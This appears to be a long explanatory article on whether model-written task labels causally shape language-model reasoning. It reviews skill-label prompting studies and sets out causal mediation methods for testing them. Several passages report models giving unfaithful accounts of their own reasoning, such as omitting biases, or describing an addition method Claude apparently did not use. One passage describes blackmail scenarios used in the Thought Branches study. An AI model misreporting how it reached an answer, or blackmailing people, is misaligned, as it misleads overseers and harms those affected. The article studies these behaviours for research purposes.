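# Testing whether the task labels a language model generates shape its reasoning

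## What a model-generated task label is, and why its influence is in doubt

A language model is a program that writes text by continuing the text it receives. A task label is a name the model writes for the kind of problem it has been given. For example, one school geometry problem is to find the radius of a triangle's inscribed circle, given that the triangle's area is numerically equal to its perimeter. In *Metacognitive Capabilities of LLMs*, Didolkar, Goyal and colleagues (2024) asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to name the skill required to solve this problem. It wrote `understanding_of_triangle_properties_and_circle_radius_calculation`. A label that specific will rarely fit another problem, so they had GPT-4 group its labels into broader families, and it placed the triangle problem under `understanding_of_triangles`.

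A triangle's area equals the radius of its inscribed circle times half its perimeter, so if the area and perimeter are the same number, the radius must be 2. Suppose a model reads the problem together with the label and answers 2. The word "triangles" in the label may have led the model to the right formula, and without it the model would have tried something else and perhaps failed. Or the model may have written the same solution anyway, and the label only describes the problem. The text is the same in both cases, so reading it can't show whether the label had any influence. Finding out requires changing the label, keeping the problem the same, and checking whether the answer changes.

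A model's prompt is the text it receives, which may include in-context examples, or solved problems given as a guide. Many models write out intermediate reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before the final answer. The labeller is the model that writes the label, and the solver is the model that answers the problem. They may be the same model run twice or two different models. Didolkar and colleagues, for example, also passed GPT-4's labels to Mixtral 8x7B, a weaker model. A solver can also write a label within its own chain of thought ("this is a modular arithmetic problem, so..."), in which case labelling and solving happen in a single run.

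A label *shapes* an answer if a different label, or no label, would have led to a different answer on the same problem. It *describes* the solution if it fits, whether or not the answer depends on it, so a label can do both.

### Three sizes of label

Researchers use the word "skill" for things of very different size, which causes a good deal of confusion.

The smallest label is a bare name, such as `modular_arithmetic` from GPT-4's list for number theory. It contains no advice, so a solver that does not know how to work with remainders will not learn how from it.

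A name can also come with an instruction. In *Metacognitive Reuse*, Didolkar, Ballas and colleagues (2025) had a model solve problems, criticise its own solutions, and write down the reusable steps as "behaviors", each with a name and a one-line instruction. The instruction for `systematic_counting` is to go through each digit's contribution without overlap, to avoid missing cases or counting them twice. With relevant behaviors in the prompt, models matched or beat their usual accuracy on competition mathematics while writing up to 46 percent fewer tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write). Because the study compared prompts with behaviors to prompts without them, it doesn't show how much of the saving came from the names and how much from the instructions.

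The largest kind is a full written procedure. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes a skill as a folder containing a file named SKILL.md and possibly other files and scripts. An agent, a model that uses tools over many steps to work on a task, starts with the name and description of every installed skill in its prompt. It reads the rest of a skill's file only when it judges the skill relevant. *Thinking with Reasoning Skills* (2026) uses a shorter version, a card with five fields: Trigger, Do, Avoid, Check and Risk.

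The size matters because a procedure can give the solver information it lacks, while a bare name can only point to something the solver already has. In one *SkillCenter* (2026) test, only the skill text documented the conventions a task required, and the right skill was decisive only for solvers that did not already know them. In the ordinary setting, skills picked by keyword search never beat irrelevant skills of the same length. The success in the first test is not evidence that names help, because no two-word name could have supplied the missing conventions.

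*Skill Use or Skill Theater?* (Hu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of a skill's name separately from the effect of its procedure. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini solved 29 percent of a set of logic problems without any skill. The correct procedure raised that score by 52 percentage points, and the same procedure under a different skill's name raised it by 50. A different procedure under the correct name lowered it by one point. Only three of the twelve models gained much from the correct procedure, so the evidence comes mainly from those three, but in them the name had almost no effect.

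Bare names may still have an effect, since they don't have to compete with a page of detailed instructions as a name above such a page does. There is also a hint that a short description can affect an agent that hasn't read the procedure it describes. In *The Regression Tax*, Tank and Nama (2026) examined 81 cases in which agents failed a question about financial documents that they had answered correctly without skills. In 14 of these, the agent never opened a skill's body, yet either its behaviour seemed to have changed in ways that matched the short descriptions in the prompt, or the same task failed in the same way with several skill libraries. These cases were classified from transcripts, and Tank and Nama ran each task only once per condition, so ordinary variation between runs may account for some of the 14.

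Each size of label therefore needs its own test, but much of the 2026 evidence concerns the larger kinds. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Zhang, 2026), a review drawing on a hundred papers, covers recent experiments on tools, stored routines and skill libraries. Zhang distinguishes whether an agent can see a skill, whether it loads it, whether it follows it, and whether the outcome improves. The second and third of these don't apply to a bare name, which has no body to load and no steps to follow. *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026) compares complete generated skills with equally long guidance about office supplies. That control is sensible for a long document but would make little sense for a two-word label.

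### Why a fitting label proves nothing about cause

GPT-4's label for the triangle problem fits, but this does not show that the label influenced the solver's reasoning. The problem contains the words "triangle", "radius" and "inscribed circle", and a labeller needs little more than those words to write the label. The solver reads the same words, so its answer can agree with the label even if it never sees the label. Statisticians would call the problem text a common cause of the label and the answer.

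The order of the text gives limited evidence about whether a label influenced an answer. In one solution that Didolkar and colleagues print, GPT-4 correctly computes sin 210° as −1/2 and then adds "Skill Used: trigonometry". That label cannot have produced the answer because it came afterward, though an earlier label was used to select the in-context examples and might have helped. A label that comes before the answer could have influenced it, but the order alone doesn't show that it did.

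A fitting label also doesn't guarantee a correct solution. When GPT-4 was asked how many diagonals a hexagon has, it labeled the skill as counting and number theory, which is reasonable. It then counted four diagonals from each corner instead of three, and answered 12 instead of 9.

Several labels can also fit one problem. Didolkar and colleagues had three models label a question about seating five Democrats and five Republicans alternately around a circular table. Mixtral wrote `combinatorics`, GPT-3.5 wrote `counting_and_probability`, and GPT-4 wrote `circular_permutation_combinatorics`. A teacher might accept all three, though only GPT-4's label hints at the key step, recognizing that rotating everyone by one chair does not give a new seating. If a good fit were evidence of influence, there would be evidence that all three labels had influenced the same solution.

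*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) calls an explanation *plausible* to the extent that it convinces people or resembles human reasoning, and *faithful* to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model reached its decision. People who look over a list of labels and find them sensible are judging plausibility. Faithfulness is hard to test because models react to trivial changes in a prompt. If removing a comma can change an answer, a change in the answer after a label is removed doesn't prove that the label's meaning mattered.

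### Reasons to take labels seriously, and reasons for doubt

There is a reasonable case that labels influence reasoning. GPT-4's skill names resemble those a mathematics teacher might choose. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, GPT-4 solved 53.9 percent when its in-context examples shared the problem's skill label and 50.3 percent when they shared only its broad topic, such as algebra. This comparison does not separate the effect of the label from that of the examples, so it does not show that the name itself helped the solver.

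Other work makes it plausible that a name alone could affect a model's reasoning. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found that Google's Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code for generating random numbers. The function's two parameters were named `max` and `min`, but they were not the maximum and minimum of its output. With inputs 10 and 2, the code returns values from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the parameters `a` and `b` and left the arithmetic unchanged, it did so in 1 of 30. This is an analogy for task labels rather than a test of them, because a programmer, not a model, chose the names, and they were part of the problem itself.

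The doubts come mostly from research on what models write about their own reasoning. An early and influential study was *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), by Miles Turpin and colleagues. As Karvonen and colleagues describe the method, researchers put a cue in the prompt, such as a suggested answer to a multiple-choice question, and then remove it. If the model's answer changes, the cue influenced it. Turpin and colleagues found that models gave biased answers without mentioning the bias in their written reasoning.

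Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes part of the internal computation a Claude model uses to add 36 and 59. Two paths ran in parallel, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other working out its last digit. When asked how it got 95, Claude described the school method of carrying the 1. It had correctly named a method that solves the problem, but apparently not the one it used. A person checking the answer against the explanation would have found nothing wrong with either. The tracing technique captures only a fraction of what happens inside the model, so its account of the computation may contain errors.

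Newer models still often misreport what influenced their answers. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, inserted sentences into models' chains of thought. The models generally followed these sentences but, when asked about the changed answer, mostly gave an unrelated reason. Text in the reasoning can therefore change an answer, which suggests that task labels might too, but a model's later account is a poor guide to whether they did.

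A model's explanation of one answer can help predict its other answers. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reading such an explanation helps an observer, itself a language model, predict the first model's answer to a slightly different question. Across 18 models, the explanations closed between 11 and 37 percent of the gap between the observers' unaided accuracy and perfect prediction. However, 5 to 15 percent of the explanations misled every observer. In one case, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 let a vehicle continue towards four men when swerving would have killed four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the men and women were exchanged.

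That positive result is encouraging for explanations in general, but it does not settle whether labels influence a model's reasoning. A label could help an observer predict the model's behaviour by revealing how the model classifies problems, even if the label has no effect on the solution.

### Who needs the answer

People who build label-based prompting need to know whether the label affects the model's reasoning. A labelling step requires an extra model call and often a list of permitted labels that someone must maintain, and a wrong label may lead to unhelpful examples. If the solver would have done equally well without the step, the step is unnecessary. If the benefit comes from the solved examples or the attached instructions, developers should improve those and need not worry about what to call them.

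The other group treats a model's stated method as evidence of how it reasons. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani et al., 2026), a survey of research on models' ability to monitor and regulate their own processing, raises the prospect of asking models about their beliefs, goals and thought processes instead of analysing their internals. The evidence it collects on whether models have that kind of self-knowledge is mixed. Suppose an auditor approves a dose partly because the model said it treated the case as a dosage calculation. If that label had no influence on the answer, the auditor has learned how the model would classify the case, but not how it arrived at the dose.

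## How a label gets from the model into the solution

A solver can read a label directly, as words in its prompt. A program can also use the label to look something up, usually solved examples, and show the solver only the results, so the label can change an answer without the solver ever seeing it. Didolkar and colleagues built their 2024 system around lookup, and several later systems start from their design.

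### Sorting a library of solved problems

The system needs a stock of problems with worked solutions. Didolkar and colleagues took these from the training portions of MATH and of GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. GPT-4 read each problem, wrote one skill name for it and gave a reason. They told it to use a very descriptive name in lower-case letters, with underscores between the words, that could serve as a dictionary key in the programming language Python. The labels were therefore written from the start in a form that a program could use to look up entries.

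GPT-4 wrote about 5,000 different names for the 7,500 MATH problems, so most names applied to only one or two problems. It wrote about 500 for the roughly 7,000 GSM8K problems. GPT-4 then grouped similar names and named each group, which reduced the MATH list to 117 labels and the GSM8K list to 22. Each of MATH's seven topics had its own list. The 406 names for probability problems, for example, became 11. Finally, GPT-4 gave each training problem a label from the short list.

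At test time, the model receives a new problem and the short list of labels, with a sample problem for each, and picks the label that fits best. The program then randomly selects solved problems with that label and puts them in the prompt as in-context examples. GPT-4 received eight examples. For "Compute sin 210°", they included sin 510° and tan(−3645°). A worked solution to sin 510° must subtract a full turn and relate the remaining angle to a familiar one, which is very close to what sin 210° requires.

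Some models of the time could not do the labelling. Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, gave no sensible skill names. Mixtral could name skills, but when asked to group them it put everything in one cluster. GPT-3.5 managed both steps. GPT-4 scored 51.9 percent on MATH with examples chosen using GPT-3.5's labels, about two points less than with examples chosen using its own.

### How much accuracy the labels added

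The table gives GPT-4's accuracy, in percent, with different ways of choosing the solved examples.

| Solved examples in the prompt | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| The same fixed set for every problem (plain chain of thought) | 42.2 | 93.00 |
| Drawn at random | not run | 92.87 |
| Chosen for long, complex solutions | 50.30 | not run |
| Same topic as the problem | 50.31 | not run |
| Same skill label as the problem | 53.88 | 94.31 |

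Didolkar and colleagues lead with an improvement of nearly 12 points over plain chain of thought on MATH. Most of that gain doesn't need a model-written label. MATH's human compilers assigned the topics, such as algebra or geometry, and matching examples on topic alone gains 8.1 points. Choosing examples for their complexity, without regard to skill, gains the same amount. The paper reports no run with random examples on MATH, so it is hard to say whether the topic match contributed anything or the baseline's fixed examples were simply poor. GPT-4's labels account for the remaining 3.57 points over topic matching.

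On GSM8K, examples matched by skill label scored 1.44 points higher than random examples, a gap small enough that it could be due to chance. They did better in 11 of 18 skill categories.

The labels also helped Mixtral, a weaker solver, which scored 28.44 percent on MATH with four skill-matched examples and 26.14 percent with four topic-matched ones. Mixtral did not write or choose the labels, since GPT-4 had labelled both the library and the test problems.

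### The examples changed along with the label

When the program switches from topic matching to skill matching, the solver gets different solved problems. If the prompt also shows the skill name, the solver gets different words as well, and the 3.57 points are then a sum:

advantage of skill matching = effect of the better-matched examples + effect of the name

The experiment measured the combined effect of the label's name and the examples. Separating the two effects would require changing the name while keeping the examples the same, and no pair of conditions in the study does this.

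One missing condition would keep the eight matched examples but give them a wrong name, such as listing sin 510° and tan(−3645°) under `matrix_operations`. Another would keep the same examples and remove every mention of a skill. If accuracy stayed near 53.88 percent in both, the label's wording would not be helping the solver, and "group 17" would work as well as `trigonometric_calculations`. If accuracy fell when the name was removed, the name would be helping beyond what the examples provide. A fall under the wrong name alone would be harder to interpret, because a false name could confuse a solver that had never benefited from the true one. Hu and colleagues' test with renamed procedures has this kind of design, but for full written instructions.

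It is unclear whether GPT-4 saw the skill names while solving the problems. Didolkar and colleagues write on their conference poster that skills serve to "select more pertinent in-context examples", and in its diagram the solver receives only the test question and the matched examples. But several printed solutions end with a line such as "Skill Used: trigonometry", so the prompt may have contained the name or asked for one. If the solver never saw a name, all 3.57 points came from the examples.

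A variant of the experiment comes close to the no-name condition. GPT-4 wrote short programs to solve the problems instead of reasoning in prose, and the printed prompt template has questions and solutions but no place for a skill name. On 500 MATH problems, GPT-4 scored 52.0 percent with four fixed code examples, 59.32 percent with three skill-matched prose examples plus one in code, and 62.00 percent with seven plus one. If the template is complete, matched examples can produce a sizeable gain with no name in the prompt. This doesn't show what adding the name would have done, and the variant had no topic-matched run for comparison.

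An example can contain information that its label doesn't mention. One printed problem asked GPT-4 to round the cube root of −25 up to the next integer (the "ceiling" function). With topic-matched examples, GPT-4 answered that the expression was undefined. With examples labelled `exponent_and_root_skills`, it gave the correct answer, −2. One of those examples asked for a sum of ceilings and defined the function, though the label doesn't mention rounding. In the failed solution, GPT-4 also wrongly stated that a negative number has no real cube root, so the definition may not have been what helped. But an experiment that changes both the label and the examples can't rule out that the definition helped.

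The error analysis also suggests that the improvement comes from the worked examples rather than the label. Didolkar and colleagues had GPT-4 sort mistakes into failures of the main skill, failures of a secondary skill, and calculation slips. They expected skill matching to help mostly with the main skill, but it reduced all three kinds of error. Good worked solutions could plausibly do this, whereas it is harder to see how the word "trigonometry" would improve arithmetic. This evidence is weak, though, because GPT-4 was both the solver and the judge.

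The study therefore supports the claim that problems sharing one of GPT-4's labels make better examples for one another than problems sharing only a topic. Mixtral's gain fits this. So does the researchers' decision to return to the detailed names from before the grouping step when they moved to six other collections of word problems. The broad labels were less effective on those narrower problems, where the important factor was how finely the labels divided the library. The study does not support the further claim that the words of a label steer the solver's reasoning.

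GPT-4's label may still reflect real knowledge of which problems need similar methods. That knowledge is useful for sorting the problems, but a separate call to the model solves them.

### When matched examples hurt

*AdaptMI* (He, Panigrahi and colleagues, 2025) tested the same kind of lookup with five small models from the Qwen and Llama families. GPT-4o-mini, a cheaper OpenAI model, gave each problem up to five labels from lists based on the 2024 ones, and the program fetched an example for each label. The small models gained almost nothing. The largest, with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), scored 74.4 percent on MATH with skill-matched examples and 74.7 percent with a fixed set.

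He et al. propose that skill-matched examples help on difficult problems and hurt on easy ones. To separate the two, they first had each model solve the problems with the fixed examples, then had another model score the steps of each solution. They counted problems with low-scoring solutions as difficult. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, skill-matched examples raised accuracy on difficult algebra from 44.8 to 55.1 percent and lowered it on easy algebra from 94.6 to 85.9 percent. Across all five models, accuracy on easy MATH problems fell by an average of about 4 percentage points.

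These figures exaggerate both effects. An "easy" problem is one on which the fixed examples had already worked, so almost any other examples would look worse on the easy problems and better on the difficult ones. On easy algebra, random examples lowered the score by 2.5 points and skill-matched examples lowered it by 8.7. On difficult algebra, random examples reached 53.9 percent, nearly as high as the matched examples, but in geometry they produced much less of the gain that the matched examples did.

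A second way of sorting the problems avoids this bias. He and colleagues graded each problem by how many attempts the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model needed without any examples. Skill-matched examples could still do worse than the fixed set on the two easiest levels, but they helped on the three hardest. The difference was not noticeable with MATH's own difficulty ratings, which people had assigned. Skill-matched examples therefore seem to do some harm on problems that are easy for that model in particular.

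One of their cases shows how a reasonable label can lead to a wrong answer. A point has two negative coordinates, lies 6 units from the x-axis and 15 units from (8, 3), and the question asks for the square of its distance from the origin. The distances allow x to be −4 or 20. Since x must be negative, it is −4, and the answer is 52. With the fixed examples, the 7-billion-parameter model found both candidates and chose correctly. The label lookup supplied examples on distances and midpoints, algebraic expressions, and arithmetic. All of these fit the problem, so a check of the label's accuracy would have found no fault, but with them the model overlooked the condition on the signs and chose the wrong candidate.

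Their remedy, AdaptMI, uses skill-matched examples only for the difficult problems and gains up to 3.6 points on MATH. A stronger version, AdaptMI+, gains up to 6 points. It uses GPT-4o-mini to identify the skills missing from the small model's poor solution, then fetches examples for those skills only. Some of the improvement may come from having another try. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 57.2 percent with AdaptMI+, but it reached 56.9 percent with the fixed examples by answering five times and taking the most common answer.

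The tests above use labels to select examples. He and colleagues also tried once to put the skills into words. GPT-4o-mini turned the missing skills into a short criticism and some hints, which the 7-billion-parameter model was given instead of the usual examples. Its accuracy was 74.4 percent, no better than with the fixed set. Adding the skill-matched examples to the hints gave 74.5 percent. The researchers suspect that the model did not use the advice.

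### Named instructions in the prompt

In *Metacognitive Reuse*, the solver does read the label names. Didolkar and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek work through 1,000 MATH training problems and write down 785 behaviors, each with a name and a short instruction. For each test problem, the program puts the roughly one hundred behaviors for that problem's topic into the prompt. MATH already provides the topic, so no model has to label the new problem first. The solver decides which instructions apply as it reasons.

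Problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, did not come with ready-made topics. The program instead represented each problem and all 1,457 available behaviors as lists of numbers and retrieved the 40 behaviors closest to the problem.

The saving of up to 46 percent in tokens was measured with names and instructions together in the prompt, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the names. Testing the same instructions with wrong names, or with no names, would show whether a name such as `behavior_inclusion_exclusion` has any effect beyond that of the instruction that follows it.

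The solver mentions the names in its chain of thought, but this doesn't settle whether they shape its reasoning, because a name sometimes appears only after the solver has taken or begun the step it describes. In one printed solution, the solver writes that it will use `behavior_translate_verbal_to_equation` and then sets up the equations. In a problem about two dice, however, it first multiplies 6 by 6 to get 36 possible outcomes and only then says that this is an application of `behavior_total_outcomes`. A few lines later it notices that it might count the double five twice, corrects for this, and then mentions inclusion-exclusion, the name for that correction.

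The study also used the behaviors for self-improvement, where a model learns from its own earlier attempts at a problem. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME was up to 10 percent higher than when the model criticised and revised an earlier solution directly. But the behaviors came from sixteen attempts at each problem, while the comparison method had only one attempt to revise. Some of the advantage could come from the extra attempts rather than from putting them in the form of behaviors.

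Labels can also enter through training. Didolkar and colleagues collected solutions that their model had written with behaviors in the prompt and trained four other models on them. The training and test prompts contained only the problems. The trained models generally did better on the AIME than models trained on ordinary solutions, and used fewer tokens. Because these prompts contain no labels to remove, testing the effect of the names would require removing them from the training solutions and training the models again.

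### Skill cards found by matching words

*Thinking with Reasoning Skills* stores cards of advice and retrieves them without classifying the new problem. A version of Google's Gemini Flash read solutions to 93,000 mathematics problems and wrote a card for each, along with 10 to 20 keywords. The card records the essential method if the solution was correct, or the mistake and how to avoid it if the solution was wrong. A search program compares the words of a new problem with each card's original problem and keywords, then puts the best-matching card in the prompt for the solver to read. The model-written keywords help to find the card, much as the skill labels helped to find examples in 2024.

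On 10,000 other problems, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 59.6 to 61.4 percent with a card, and it wrote about a fifth less. Stronger models had less room to improve. Gemini 3 Flash rose from 94.8 to 95.5 percent, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B stayed at 93.7, and ByteDance's Doubao fell from 95.1 to 94.9 while writing 59 percent fewer tokens. The test problems were not in the library, but a card made from a near-duplicate could still contain part of an answer.

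Some models received other instructions along with the retrieved card. According to the appendix on prompts, Doubao's default prompt included an instruction to stay under a token budget, and GPT-OSS's included one to use no more than five words per step of reasoning. The direct comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the saving came from the cards.

A smaller experiment on 500 problems varied only what the search program retrieved. GPT-OSS scored 90.6 percent with nothing retrieved, 91.2 with cards from the full library, and 87.2 with raw solved examples. Doubao scored 92.8, 92.6 and 92.0 in the same conditions. The form of the retrieved material clearly mattered for GPT-OSS, but the cards' advantage over retrieving nothing was three problems out of 500. Solved examples had helped GPT-4 in 2024 but made the newer GPT-OSS worse, although this time a word search chose the examples instead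 of a skill label.

The researchers also gave the models mathematics cards for unrelated tasks, such as judging whether a film review was positive or sorting news stories by subject. Doubao lost one point on average. GPT-OSS gained 1.75 points, about as much as GPT-4o-mini had gained from relevant cards on mathematics problems. The two gains aren't directly comparable because the tasks and models differ, but a rise in accuracy after a card is added to the prompt is not enough to show that the solver used the card's advice.

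## What it means for a label to cause an answer

Researchers often draw causal claims as a diagram, with letters for variables and arrows for possible influences. A diagram for task labels needs four letters: Q for the question, L for the label, R for the reasoning text and A for the answer.

```
Q → L → R → A
Q → R
Q → A
```

The top line shows how a label shapes an answer. The labeller reads the question and writes the label, the label steers the reasoning, and the reasoning leads to the answer. The other two arrows bypass the label. The solver can pick a method from the question without using the label, or it can settle on an answer from the question alone, regardless of the reasoning it then writes.

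There is some evidence for both of these arrows. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wan, Jia and Li, 2025) measured how strongly small open models favoured each option of a multiple-choice question before any reasoning. When Mistral-7B was confident at the start on commonsense questions, it tended to write shorter reasoning that supported the option it already favoured. The study looked only at correlations, so it did not show that the initial preference caused the reasoning.

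Some systems need more arrows. If a program uses the label to look up solved examples, the examples come between L and R. If the label is in the solver's prompt, the solver can also use it while writing the final answer, which adds a direct arrow from L to A.

### Setting a label and observing one

The notation do(L = l) means that an experimenter sets the label to l, whatever the labeller would have written, and changes nothing else. This removes the arrow from Q to L, because the question no longer affects the label. The chance of a right answer when the label is set this way is P(right | do(L = l)). It can be very different from P(right | L = l), the share of right answers among problems to which the labeller gave the label l.

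Suppose a solver gets 95 percent of the problems labelled `basic_arithmetic` right and 60 percent of those labelled `number_theory`. We wouldn't expect writing `basic_arithmetic` above the number theory problems to raise the score on them to 95 percent, because the labels go with different problems, and some problems are harder.

The mistake is less obvious when the model chooses when to use something. In *Skill Following*, Cho and Park (2026) gave 17 models a search tool for a small library of written skills and ran every task with and without the tool. On a sample of 80 Python programming tasks, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 31.6 points higher on the tasks where it fetched a skill than on those where it did not. But it scored 9.1 points lower on the tasks where it fetched one than it had on the same tasks without the tool, so those tasks were apparently easier to begin with. The error can also be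 in the opposite direction. On another set of programming tasks, Qwen3-235B scored 7.0 points lower where it fetched a skill than where it did not, but 15.5 points higher on those tasks than it had without the tool. These figures are only rough measures of the skill text's effect, because each comes from 80 tasks or fewer and removing the tool also removed its description from the prompt.

Observation alone can sometimes show that a label affects a model's answers to a single question. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may label the same problem `combinatorics` in some runs and `probability` in others. If the model writes the label first, chance alone determines which label each run gets, so a reliable difference in accuracy between the two groups of runs is an effect of the label. If the model reasons before it writes the label, that reasoning might have led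 to both the label and the answer, so the comparison has to use runs with identical text up to the label.

### The effects an experiment can estimate

Let Y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let E be the average over problems and repeated runs. The total effect of setting label l instead of l₀ is

E[Y | do(L = l)] − E[Y | do(L = l₀)]

where l₀ can be another label or no label. It includes every route from the label to the answer.

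To measure how much of the question's influence passes through the label, the experimenter must also vary the question. For example, the two questions could be how many ways five people can sit in a row, and how many ways they can sit in a circle if only their positions relative to one another count. The answers are 120 and 24. The table gives invented percentages for how often a solver answers 24.

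| | Label `linear_arrangements` | Label `circular_arrangements` |
|---|---|---|
| Row question | 0 | 10 |
| Round-table question | 70 | 95 |

Changing both the question and its label from the row version to the round-table version raises the figure by 95 points. Changing only the label raises it by 10 points, and statisticians call this effect through the label the natural indirect effect. Changing only the question raises it by 70 points, and this effect, which bypasses the label, is the natural direct effect. Splitting an effect in this way is called causal mediation analysis.

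The two parts add up to 80, not 95, because in this example the label helps more when it fits the question. Changing only the label on the round-table question makes a difference of 25 points instead of 10. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) showed that the parts add up in linear systems but need not do so in others. So the share of the answer due to the label may have no single value.

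The same crossing works one step later, with the label as the thing that changes and the reasoning as the go-between.

| Effect | Runs to compare |
|---|---|
| Total effect of setting a label | Same question, with label l and with another label or none |
| Question's effect through the label | Same question, with its own label and with another question's label |
| Question's effect that bypasses the label | Two questions, both with the first question's label |
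| Label's effect through the reasoning | Same question without the label, followed by reasoning written with the label and reasoning written without it |
| Label's effect that bypasses the reasoning | Same question and same reasoning, with the label in the prompt and without it |

These comparisons measure the effects correctly only if the edit changes the label and leaves everything else the same, including any solved examples in the prompt. The solver must also respond to a borrowed label or borrowed reasoning as it would to its own, which it may not do if the text looks out of place. A single pair of runs is weak evidence because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time.

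Natural effects are easier to measure in models than in people. Pearl explains that they are hard to measure in medicine because an experimenter would have to observe the same patient both treated and untreated. With a model, the experimenter can run both seating questions, save the two labels, and put either label into either prompt.

### Possible influence and ordinary influence

In another invented experiment, the solver attempts 100 problems. It gets 80 right with the model's own label, 78 with no label, and 60 with a wrong label. Replacing the model's label with a wrong one lowers the score by 20 points, so the solver does respond to labels. But the model's own label adds only 2 points over having none.

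The 20-point difference shows that a label can change the answer when an experimenter imposes it on the solver. Only the 2-point difference bears on whether the model's own label improves accuracy in ordinary use. The same solver could easily show both differences. It may recognise the kind of problem without a label, so a correct label tells it little, while a wrong one misleads it. A developer deciding whether to add a labelling step needs the 2-point difference, while the 20-point difference is more relevant to someone worried about labelling mistakes.

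The 2 is also a net figure. The label might have corrected five answers and made three correct ones wrong, which would mean it changed at least eight. Hu and colleagues therefore define two measures for each problem. Reliance is 1 if the answers with and without the skill differ, and signed utility is +1 if the change helps, −1 if it hurts and 0 otherwise. They add that an unchanged answer does not rule out a change in the model's internal computation.

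Pearl draws a similar distinction between controlled effects, where the experimenter sets the intermediate step to a chosen value, and natural effects, where that step keeps the value it would have had without the treatment. In his example, a patient takes aspirin only when receiving a certain drug, and the drug works only in combination with aspirin. If the patient takes no aspirin, as would happen without the drug, the drug has no effect. If a doctor makes the patient take aspirin regardless, the drug works. Both results are correct, but a doctor who had only one of them could easily draw the wrong conclusion about the other.

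Much of the evidence that text in a chain of thought affects answers comes from experiments in which researchers inserted the text. Hao and colleagues, for instance, ran each of 50 queries 100 times per model with and without an inserted hint. With that many runs, chance is unlikely to explain the hints' effect on answers. But the researchers wrote the hints, so the results don't show how often sentences the models write themselves affect their answers.

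Forced text can exaggerate ordinary influence, as in the invented example, but it can also understate it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) inserted sentences into models' reasoning in scenarios where the model could blackmail someone or expose a secret. Handwritten sentences, and sentences copied from other chains of thought, barely changed how often it did so, and models often ignored or quickly overrode them. The researchers then sampled the model's own continuations until one expressed the intended meaning, and inserted that sentence instead. The effects were much larger, and for some kinds of sentence the blackmail stopped altogether. A solver might likewise ignore or override a label it would never have written, and the experimenter would then underestimate how much the solver depends on its own labels.

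### Replacing the instruction and the reasoning

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, used this kind of diagram to study the chain of thought as a whole. Their three variables were the instruction, the chain of thought and the answer, with no variable for a task label. The instruction included the task description and its wording, while the question stayed the same, so the instruction is not the Q in the diagram above.

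They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Llama 2 models on addition, multiplication, GSM8K and the logic datasets ProofWriter, FOLIO and LogiQA. To change the reasoning, they put random digits into the mathematical steps or negated the last third of the logical statements. They also substituted correct reasoning where a dataset included it. To change the instruction, they had GPT-4 rewrite it for a different role, such as a chef or a detective, or added a sentence suggesting a wrong answer. They drew an arrow from the reasoning or the instruction to the answer if changing it significantly changed accuracy (p < 0.01) in McNemar's test, which compares the number of answers that went from right to wrong with the number that went from wrong to right.

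GPT-3.5 behaved very differently across tasks. On GSM8K, randomising its reasoning lowered its accuracy from 74.2 to 1.8 percent and correct reasoning raised it to 100 percent, while a wrong suggestion in the instruction made almost no difference. On addition, randomising the reasoning lowered accuracy only from 78.2 to 76.4 percent, but the wrong suggestion lowered it to 22.8 percent.

Each of the 24 combinations of model and task fell into one of four structures.

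| Structure | What affects the answer | Cases | Where Bao and colleagues found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal chain | Reasoning only | 4 | GPT-3.5 on GSM8K and FOLIO; GPT-4 on GSM8K and multiplication |
| Common cause | Instruction only | 5 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 7B on addition; Llama 2 7B on FOLIO and LogiQA |
| Full connection | Both | 10 | All four models on ProofWriter; Llama 2 70B on addition, multiplication and GSM8K; GPT-3.5 on multiplication and LogiQA; Llama 2 7B on GSM8K |
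| Isolation | Neither | 5 | GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B on FOLIO and LogiQA; Llama 2 7B on multiplication |

In the common-cause structure, the model's reasoning accompanies the answer but does not produce it. In six-digit addition, for example, GPT-4 wrote incorrect steps and then the correct sum in 74.4 percent of cases. A task label that only describes the solution would, like those steps, accompany the answer without producing it.

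The four structures look more distinct than they are, because each arrow depends on a significance test and the datasets differ in size. GPT-3.5 lost 4.0 points on 600 LogiQA problems when its reasoning was random, and this drop counted as an arrow. In the group's later paper, GPT-4 lost 4.9 points on the 204 FOLIO problems, but the drop did not count as an arrow. An arrow can therefore be missing because the sample was small as well as because the effect was small.

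The choice of edit also affects the result. Bao and colleagues found that negating statements at the beginning or in the middle of the reasoning had little effect, so they negated those at the end. When they mixed up names or the order of the steps, the models typically started a new line of reasoning. They settled on edits that the models would follow. This is a sensible way to show that the reasoning can influence the answer, but it tells us less about whether it ordinarily does.

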